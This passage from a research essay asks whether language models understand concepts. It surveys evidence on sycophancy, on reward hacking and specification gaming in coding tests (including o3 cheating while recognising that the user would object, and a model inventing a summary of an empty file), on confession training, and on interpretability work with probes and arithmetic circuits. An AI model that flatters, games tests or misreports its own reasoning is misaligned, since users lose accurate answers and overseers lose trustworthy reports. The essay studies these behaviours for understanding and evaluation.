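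Human preferences are an obvious source from which models could learn flattery. In two experiments with 1,604 people, Cheng and colleagues compared flattering and non-flattering answers about personal conflicts. The flattering answers made people surer that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet people rated them about 9 per cent higher for quality and trusted the model more. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a set of tests for sycophancy, also found that the human preference datasets used in training implicitly reward sycophancy.

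It is less clear how much of the flattery comes from that training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026; RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback) says that most earlier evidence is observational. The cause could be the preferences, the method developers use to train on them, or both together. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because people's comparisons always mix up good answers with agreeable ones. That seems too strong, because a rater who isn't involved in a dispute has much less reason to prefer the answer that flatters one side, and developers could show her the model's replies to both sides.

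Agreeing with users is not always flattery, since they are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a test called SycoDrift, which labels each of the user's claims as valid or not so a grader can tell when the model should have disagreed.

If a model clears whoever is asking, it may lack a stable concept of behaving badly, or it may have one but not report what it implies. The tester could ask instead about a stranger who hung rubbish on a tree. If the model criticises the stranger, it can recognise the fault, and flattery affects only what it tells the culprit. If it clears the stranger too, it probably has lenient standards. The charity's manager could run a similar test by pasting in the polite blackmail twice, once after "This isn't a threat, is it?" and once after "This is a threat, isn't it?"

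### Understanding an instruction and not carrying it out

The clerk who keeps quiet about the subtle threat understands his instruction but doesn't carry it out. Models that cheat on programming tests may also understand their instructions without carrying them out.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task forbids. Its task-length estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored those attempts.

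| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The model's outputs are the same in the first and last rows, but one estimate is more than twenty times the other because it depends on whether METR counts those outputs as carrying out the instruction. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure is reasonable if the question is whether the model did as it was told, but it doesn't follow that the model didn't understand the task or couldn't have done it honestly.

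There is some direct evidence that models can tell when the user would object. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3, when asked whether a plan to cheat it had just produced fitted the user's intention, answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. But on some tasks it reliably said that its cheating was what the user wanted, so misunderstanding may explain part of the behaviour.

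An answer given afterwards might also be a new judgement that played no part in the model's planning. People often see what was wrong with an idea only when asked about it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes cases that hindsight can't explain, where models wrote down the rules of a game and dismissed the legitimate moves before breaking the rules. The paper presents these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common this behaviour is.

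*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined what models wrote in 681 runs that two judges had classed as cheating. In 291 runs, the model named the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy. In another 113, about one in six of all the runs, it explicitly questioned whether the method was valid. A model may recognise that it is cheating without saying so, but these figures are weaker evidence than o3's ten answers that cheating models generally recognise that they are cheating.

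Instructions against cheating sometimes help. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested leading models, mostly from 2025, in eight situations where an unintended action would score well. Every model took such actions at least sometimes in most of the situations. Telling the models not to exploit particular features made this much less common but didn't eliminate it. A model that couldn't understand what it was asked to avoid would not be expected to improve.

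One of their situations tests directly whether a model will follow the truth or the judge. The model gets a multiple-choice question and is told that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer. Models often chose that answer, but this is hard to interpret, since a student who knew what the examiner wanted might also choose it and feel that she had followed instructions. Another situation is clearer. The model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty, and the program that grades the work checks only its format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented a summary of the missing article, which nobody who asks for a summary wants.

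Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They measured a model's judgement of whether a program was correct separately from its prediction of whether the tests would accept it. They trained models, including a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, to pass programming tests with deliberate loopholes. At intervals, they asked about the same group of programs, which passed these tests but failed a complete set of tests. Early in training, the model defended 82 per cent of these programs as correct and acknowledged that 11 per cent were wrong. Later it defended 14 per cent and acknowledged that 74 per cent were wrong, although by then it was cheating far more often.

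The researchers also took a model that was already cheating in about 40 per cent of its attempts and began to reward only programs that solved the problem. Cheating fell to 3 per cent, but the model remained about as good at recognising which programs would pass the flawed tests without solving the problem. When the researchers brought back the flawed tests, the model returned to frequent cheating in 22 training steps, compared with 164 the first time. Its behaviour at any one stage would therefore have been a poor guide to its ability to tell correct programs from programs that only passed the tests.

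These results depend on other models' scoring of the trained model's writing. Human checkers agreed with the scores on 92 per cent of the examples they audited, but Beigi and colleagues don't give kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Kappa would be 0.84 if the labels were evenly split between yes and no, but only about 0.56 if nine in ten were "no". The shift from 11 to 74 per cent is probably too large for scoring errors to explain, but smaller differences in the study deserve more caution.

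OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training a model to report, in a second output called a "confession", whether it followed its instructions. Graders reward the confession only for honesty, and an admission doesn't count against the main answer. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* (2025), the model broke its instructions without admitting it in about 4.4 per cent of all cases on average, including those where it obeyed. If it broke its instructions a fifth of the time, it would have failed to admit about 22 per cent of its violations.

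Rewarding honest confessions should favour true ones when the graders can check what the model did. If they can't check, a false confession that they would believe earns the same reward as a true one, so the reward doesn't favour a direct translator, which reports what the model knows, over a human simulator, which reports what the graders would believe.

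## Whether internal workings matter and what inspecting them shows

A direct translator and a human simulator give the same answers wherever people can check them, but they reach those answers in different ways. Many philosophers think that grasping a concept depends partly on how a system reaches its answers. Researchers can now partly examine how language models reach theirs.

### Thoughts with parts

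In 1982 the philosopher Gareth Evans argued that concepts must recombine freely. If a woman can think that John is happy and can think about Harry, she must be able to think that Harry is happy. Otherwise her thought that John is happy would be a single unit, with no concept of happiness in it. Butlin's condition that a chatbot must be able to recombine what it represents is a version of this requirement.

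A year earlier, Evans had imagined a language of ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker has learnt each sentence separately, and a second has learnt the 20 words and how to combine them. Both use all 100 sentences correctly, so their speech doesn't show the difference. But if the second speaker forgets what "John" means, she loses all ten sentences about John, while the first can forget one of them and keep the other nine. Nobody can make a person forget a chosen word, but researchers can switch off parts of a network and see which answers it loses.

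Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, draws a related contrast between representing something and looking up an answer, as Block's machine does. He says that an internal state represents a feature of the world, or of the system's input, if it meets four conditions:

- Information: knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the feature.
- Exploitability: the system can use that information.
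- Behaviour: using it lets the system deal with the feature robustly, so that small changes in circumstances don't upset it.
- Role: the state is among the causes of that behaviour.

A map of Toronto carries information about both the city's streets and the printer's ink. A driver uses it only to find her way, so it represents the streets and not the ink. Yetman doesn't claim that all four conditions are necessary, and he leaves open whether a model's representations amount to concepts.

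He argues that behaviour alone can't show whether a system has such a state. In one example, Maha is driving home by a memorised route when her partner asks her to collect their children from school, and she arrives home with them. She may have used a map, tried every road, or kept turning right in a town where that happens to work. If she had come home without them, she might still have had a perfect map but been stopped by roadworks.

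Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and distinguish three tiers of it:

- In conceptual understanding, a model has an internal feature that unites the different appearances of one thing or property, such as many descriptions of the same bridge.
- In state-of-the-world understanding, it connects these features in ways that reflect contingent facts, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball, and may keep track as the facts change.
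- In principled understanding, it no longer relies on memorised facts, because it has a compact circuit that embodies the principle connecting them.

These tiers describe how far a model's understanding goes, not which concept it has. A network that followed the physical-harm rule could have a single feature that responds to violent threats in every language and still miss the blackmail.

### Whether this changes the subject

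Wittgenstein said that anyone who calls knowing the alphabet a state of an apparatus needs a criterion for that state besides what the apparatus does. A follower of his could accept that researchers may find such a criterion for networks, but object that it isn't a criterion of understanding. Teachers could tell which children understood addition long before anybody knew about neurons. If a scientist found the arrangement of neurons typical of people who can add in a boy who got every sum wrong, his teacher wouldn't conclude that he could add.

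This is a good objection to *defining* understanding as an internal state, but the state can still be evidence of understanding. In *The Blue Book*, dictated in the 1930s, Wittgenstein distinguished the criteria that define a thing from symptoms, which experience has shown to accompany those criteria. If doctors define angina as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus, a sore throat is only a symptom of it. He added that people often can't say which is which without deciding arbitrarily. A mechanism could therefore begin as a symptom of understanding and later become part of what people mean by the word.

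Evidence from a system's internal workings is most useful for untried cases, where, as Queloz and Beckmann argue, a track record may be a poor guide. But researchers first have to use behaviour to establish which mechanisms accompany competent work.

### How researchers look inside

At each layer of a network, a long list of numbers holds what the network has computed from the text so far. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. They often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, so that the further a point lies in that direction, the more strongly the network represents the concept.

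To find a direction for threats, a researcher could run several hundred labelled messages through the model and save the list of numbers, *x*, that each one produces at a chosen layer. She then fits a probe, with weights *w* and a constant *b*, so that the score *w* · *x* + *b* is positive for threats and negative for other messages. Suppose each list had only two numbers, the weights were (2, −1) and the constant was −1. A message that produced (3, 1) would score 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, and one that produced (1, 4) would score 2 − 4 − 1 = −3. She then tests the probe on messages she didn't use to fit it.

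If every example labelled as a threat was violent, the direction may represent violence rather than threat. Yetman describes a real case in which probes separated true statements from false ones with 72 to 97 per cent accuracy. Their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases to below chance, because they had detected something that merely accompanied truth in the originals.

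Even an accurate probe may detect a signal that the network doesn't use. A powerful probe may also compute something that the network can't. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, but these can miss information stored in a form they can't read.

Othello-GPT is a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It almost always produced legal moves, even in games from a quarter of the game tree that its training had left out. In 2023 researchers tried to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity, but simple probes for "black" and "white" did badly. Neel Nanda and colleagues then used simple probes for "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, and could read the board almost perfectly. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description to the other, but the network's own representation was closer to "mine" and "yours".

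In activation steering, a researcher changes a model's internal activations along a chosen direction and watches the output. When two teams altered Othello-GPT's internal record of a disc on the board, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. This is strong evidence that the model used the record, though it seemed to rely on the record less near the end of a game.

Researchers usually trace a circuit by switching off components, or copying a component's activity from one prompt into another, and seeing which changes affect the answer. Anthropic has developed a more detailed method, which replaces parts of a model with units that each respond mostly to one concept. Researchers calculate how much each unit contributes to later ones, then discard the weak links to produce an attribution graph.

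Queloz and Beckmann describe a graph of features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. The graph linked her symptoms to features for preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, and linked those features to further signs of it. When researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's leading suggestion became decreased appetite, a sign of a rival diagnosis.

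| Method | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The information is there to be read | Whether the network uses it, and whether it concerns the intended concept |
| Steering | Changing the signal changes the output | Whether the signal does this at its ordinary strength |
| Switching off or copying activity | These components contribute to these answers | Whether other components could do the same work |
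| Attribution graph | A likely route from one prompt to one output | What happens on other prompts, and in the parts the graph fails to capture |

### How networks add

The clearest circuit for addition comes from a tiny network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The network at first memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent.

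The network had learned to represent numbers as turns of a wheel with 113 positions. Turning the wheel 55 steps and then 71 more brings it to position 13. On a single wheel, 12 and 14 score almost as well as 13, so the network used five wheels that turn at different speeds. Only the right answer scores well on all five. Beckmann and Queloz regard this as principled understanding because one compact procedure replaced a table of separate facts.

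Larger models also use periodic features, which repeat at regular intervals as numbers increase. In 2024 Tianyi Zhou and colleagues found them in language models further trained on arithmetic. A feature with period 10 tracks a number's last digit, and one with period 2 tracks whether it is odd or even. Features with longer periods help to approximate the answer, and those with shorter periods refine it.

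Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, consider this account incomplete. They studied four models without extra arithmetic training, using problems whose numbers and answers each fit in a single token, which meant numbers up to 1,000 for Llama3-8B. By copying activity between prompts, they located a circuit that accounted for 96 per cent of that model's performance on problems it got right. In each later layer, about 200 neurons, or 1.5 per cent, made most of the layer's contribution to the answer.

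Many of these neurons followed a simple heuristic. For 226 − 68, one neuron became active because the answer lay between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of all the answers in that range. Others responded to an even first number or to other patterns. No single neuron picked out 158, but together they gave it the highest score. The researchers matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one heuristic. Switching off a heuristic's neurons lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and lowered it by less on other problems. The researchers concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a robust algorithm nor a memorised table.

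Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found something more unified in Llama-3.1-8B. When they asked it questions such as "What month is six months after August?", the model added 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turned 14 into February. Earlier work had shown that the model represents the months as a circle, so it could have moved six places around that circle instead. The researchers could read the circle where the word "August" appeared, but where the model combined August with six, the circle appeared only several layers after that step.

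To test this, the researchers copied activity from the months question into an ordinary sum, and the model tended to answer 14. Copying activity from 6 + 8 into the months question made it answer "February". For "four months after March", changing the total from 7 to 6 made the model favour June over July, although the researchers had to apply the change at ten times the ordinary strength.

Just 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons there, did most of the calculation for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off the layer's other neurons instead left it at 86 per cent. We would expect Evans's word-learner to use one set of parts for several tasks in this way. The study covers only one model, though, and doesn't explain how that model turns 14 into February.

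The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds when a total leaves a certain remainder on division by 5 is a simple heuristic by itself, but part of a circular arrangement when considered with its neighbours. Nikankin and colleagues also defined their heuristics by patterns that people can recognise, which they admit may impose human categories on the model.

### Another way of adding, or another rule

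A child counting on her fingers and an accountant carrying digits use different methods, but they can both be adding. An unfamiliar method therefore doesn't show that a network follows a rule other than addition. Showing this would require cases where the mechanism reliably favours an answer other than the sum.

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 it got wrong. On average, slightly more heuristics were relevant to the problems it got wrong, but they gave somewhat less support to the right answer. The errors look more like cases where the right answer narrowly lost out to another than like exceptions to a rule the model otherwise follows.

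Queloz and Beckmann warn against concluding that a model doesn't understand a task just because it relies partly on a crude heuristic. When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found that one pathway estimated the total at about 92 and another computed its last digit, 5. Neither is a method of addition on its own, but together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

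Part of the mechanism may nevertheless follow a different rule from the whole. Feucht and colleagues found periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which all divide 100 exactly, so wheels with these periods can't distinguish 125 from 25. By themselves, they would treat Kripke's 68 + 57 as 25. Consistent with this, copying in activity for 14 also made 114 more likely in the experiments. The complete model adds numbers up to 100 accurately, so something else must supply the hundreds. Feucht and colleagues suspect that they missed some neurons with longer periods.

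The evidence therefore favours another way of computing plus for short numbers, but it is much weaker for long ones. In a small Llama model trained on sums, Barman and colleagues could read the last digit of each number from the network's activity, but found hardly any trace of the last digit of the total. A failed probe is only weak evidence of absence, as the Othello-GPT work showed. But even where the network's representation of numbers improved, accuracy collapsed on numbers with more digits, so representing numbers well evidently does not guarantee a procedure that extends to longer ones.

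Inspecting a model's internal workings may eventually let us predict which new cases it will get right. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) locates a reference circuit and uses it to predict whether a model will solve individual problems written in another format. Such a prediction is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a model than a diagram of how it solved one sum.

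### Explaining one method and using another

When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the graph had shown it using a different method.

Claude's explanation is a good account of how to add, and the training text contains many like it. Claude could have learned to add from one set of examples and to explain addition from another, and nothing in training required the two to match. A mismatch doesn't show that Claude lacks the concept of addition, since a person who has added in her head for forty years might also describe the method she was taught at school. But because the explanation and the method can differ, a model's account of its own reasoning is poor evidence of which rule it follows. The charity's model may have flagged a message because it contained the word "kill",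 even if its explanation is that the sender was trying to coerce someone.

Inspection can reveal that a model performs well by relying on a shortcut. In one study that Queloz and Beckmann describe, researchers trained GPT-2 to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, which it did reliably. They looked inside the model and found that it was using the names of actors who tended to appear in favourable or unfavourable reviews. Swapping in an actor with the opposite association often reversed its classification.

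Inspecting a model's internal workings can also reveal competence that its behaviour hides. Another small model learned to predict the next turn in taxi journeys through Manhattan. It made some impossible moves and did badly when researchers forced detours on it, so they concluded that it had nothing close to a true street map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later recovered a faithful map from the model's internal activity. On long or disrupted journeys, the model recorded the taxi's position on that map too weakly and sometimes lost track of it.

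Queloz and Beckmann therefore ask for more than a sound mechanism somewhere in the network. The current case must activate the mechanism, the network must apply it correctly, and the mechanism must control the output. They distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, which depends on how accurate and general the mechanism is, from how reliably that understanding controls what the model does. By this distinction, the taxi model had a good map that did not reliably control its output.

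### A bridge in many languages

The best-known concept feature stands for the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's researchers found it in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activity using only a few active units at a time. Re-expressing the activity this way helps because a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron usually helps represent many of them.

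The feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge's name, to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions in several languages and to photographs. It reached its highest levels only when the bridge was present, which suggests that it doesn't represent bridges or famous landmarks in general. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

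This is hard to explain by the surface form of words, since a photograph shares no letters with a description. But the Golden Gate Bridge is a single object with clearer boundaries than the concept of "threat". Other features are more abstract, such as one for transport infrastructure that responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes. A single label may also cover several related features, as it does for Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

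Researchers could test whether the charity's model has a feature for threats by checking that a candidate feature responds to the polite blackmail but not to the cable warning. If the model accepts images, the feature should also respond to the photograph of the manager's daughter.

### Directions for following instructions

Some features concern the task rather than its subject. Beckmann and Queloz list features for jokes, refusals to answer and requests to summarise. Two 2024 studies looked for directions related to instructions more generally.

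Juyeon Heo and colleagues found a direction in a model's representation of the prompt that predicted whether its response would comply with the instruction. Moving the representation along that direction made compliance more likely. The direction generalized to new tasks but not to new types of instruction, and it was more closely related to the prompt's phrasing than to the task's difficulty. It therefore doesn't seem to reflect a general grasp of what following an instruction means. The direction may help explain why the Qwen models that Farajidizaji and Raina tested followed some wordings of a reversed instruction and not others.

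Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues measured the difference in a model's activity between prompts with and without a particular instruction. When they added that difference to the model's activity on another prompt, the model tended to follow the instruction even though the prompt didn't contain it. They could also combine several instructions, which is at least a modest form of the recombination that Evans required. This shows that the effect of an instruction can be separated from its words. But their instructions concerned format, length and which words to include, so the results provide as little evidence as IFEval scores do about whether a model grasps a concept like "threat".

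### Kripke's question about a circuit

The sceptic can ask of a circuit what he asked of a person. What makes it a circuit for plus rather than for quus?

The finite number of cases isn't always a difficulty. The clock-arithmetic network accepts only 113 × 113, or 12,769, pairs of numbers, and a computer can try them all. But if a fault made the network answer 14 instead of 13 to 55 + 71, Kripke's point about machines that break down would still apply, because nothing in the wiring shows whether 14 is a mistake or the right answer for another function.

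One answer, which Beckmann and Queloz report, is that training gives internal states a function, much as natural selection gives hearts the function of pumping blood. A state whose function is to represent the bridge is then in error if it becomes active for something else, and we can say so without appealing to anyone's intentions. But this answer leaves the exact function unspecified. If every threat in the training examples was violent, training selected the state equally for detecting threats and for detecting violence. Even the clock-arithmetic network was trained on only some of the pairs. A defender can say that training selected a mechanism that extends to the rest. But it extends to them only if nothing breaks, and the sceptic wants to know what entitles us to set breakages aside.

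Inspection does much better with the problem of evidence. A network that followed quus would need a component that detected when a number was 57 or more and replaced the total with 5. Suppose a search would find such a component four times in five if it existed, and would report one by mistake one time in twenty if it didn't. If the search finds nothing, the odds in favour of plus are multiplied by 0.95 ÷ 0.2, or 4.75, so starting odds of 99 to 1 become about 470 to 1. Testing the network on a thousand more sums of numbers below 57 would leave the odds unchanged. The same search could find exceptions at 100 or at four million without anyone having to think of those thresholds first.

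How much inspecting a model's circuits helps depends on how thorough the search is. The circuits found so far leave part of each model's behaviour unexplained, and an exception could lie in that part. Queloz and Beckmann also report a 2026 study in which researchers searched GPT-2 twenty times for a set of connections sufficient for a task, each time discouraging the reuse of connections from earlier searches. They found several sets with little overlap. Finding no exception in one circuit is therefore limited reassurance if the model can use a different circuit on the next case.

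A model's answer can conflict with a result it computed internally. That is a reason to call the answer a slip, but the conflict alone doesn't show which of the two is wrong. When Llama-3.1-8B gave the wrong month for questions like "twenty months after October", Feucht and colleagues found that it had usually computed the right total, which is 30 in that example. They can tell that the month is the error because they know from their own grasp of addition, not from the network, that twenty months after October is June.
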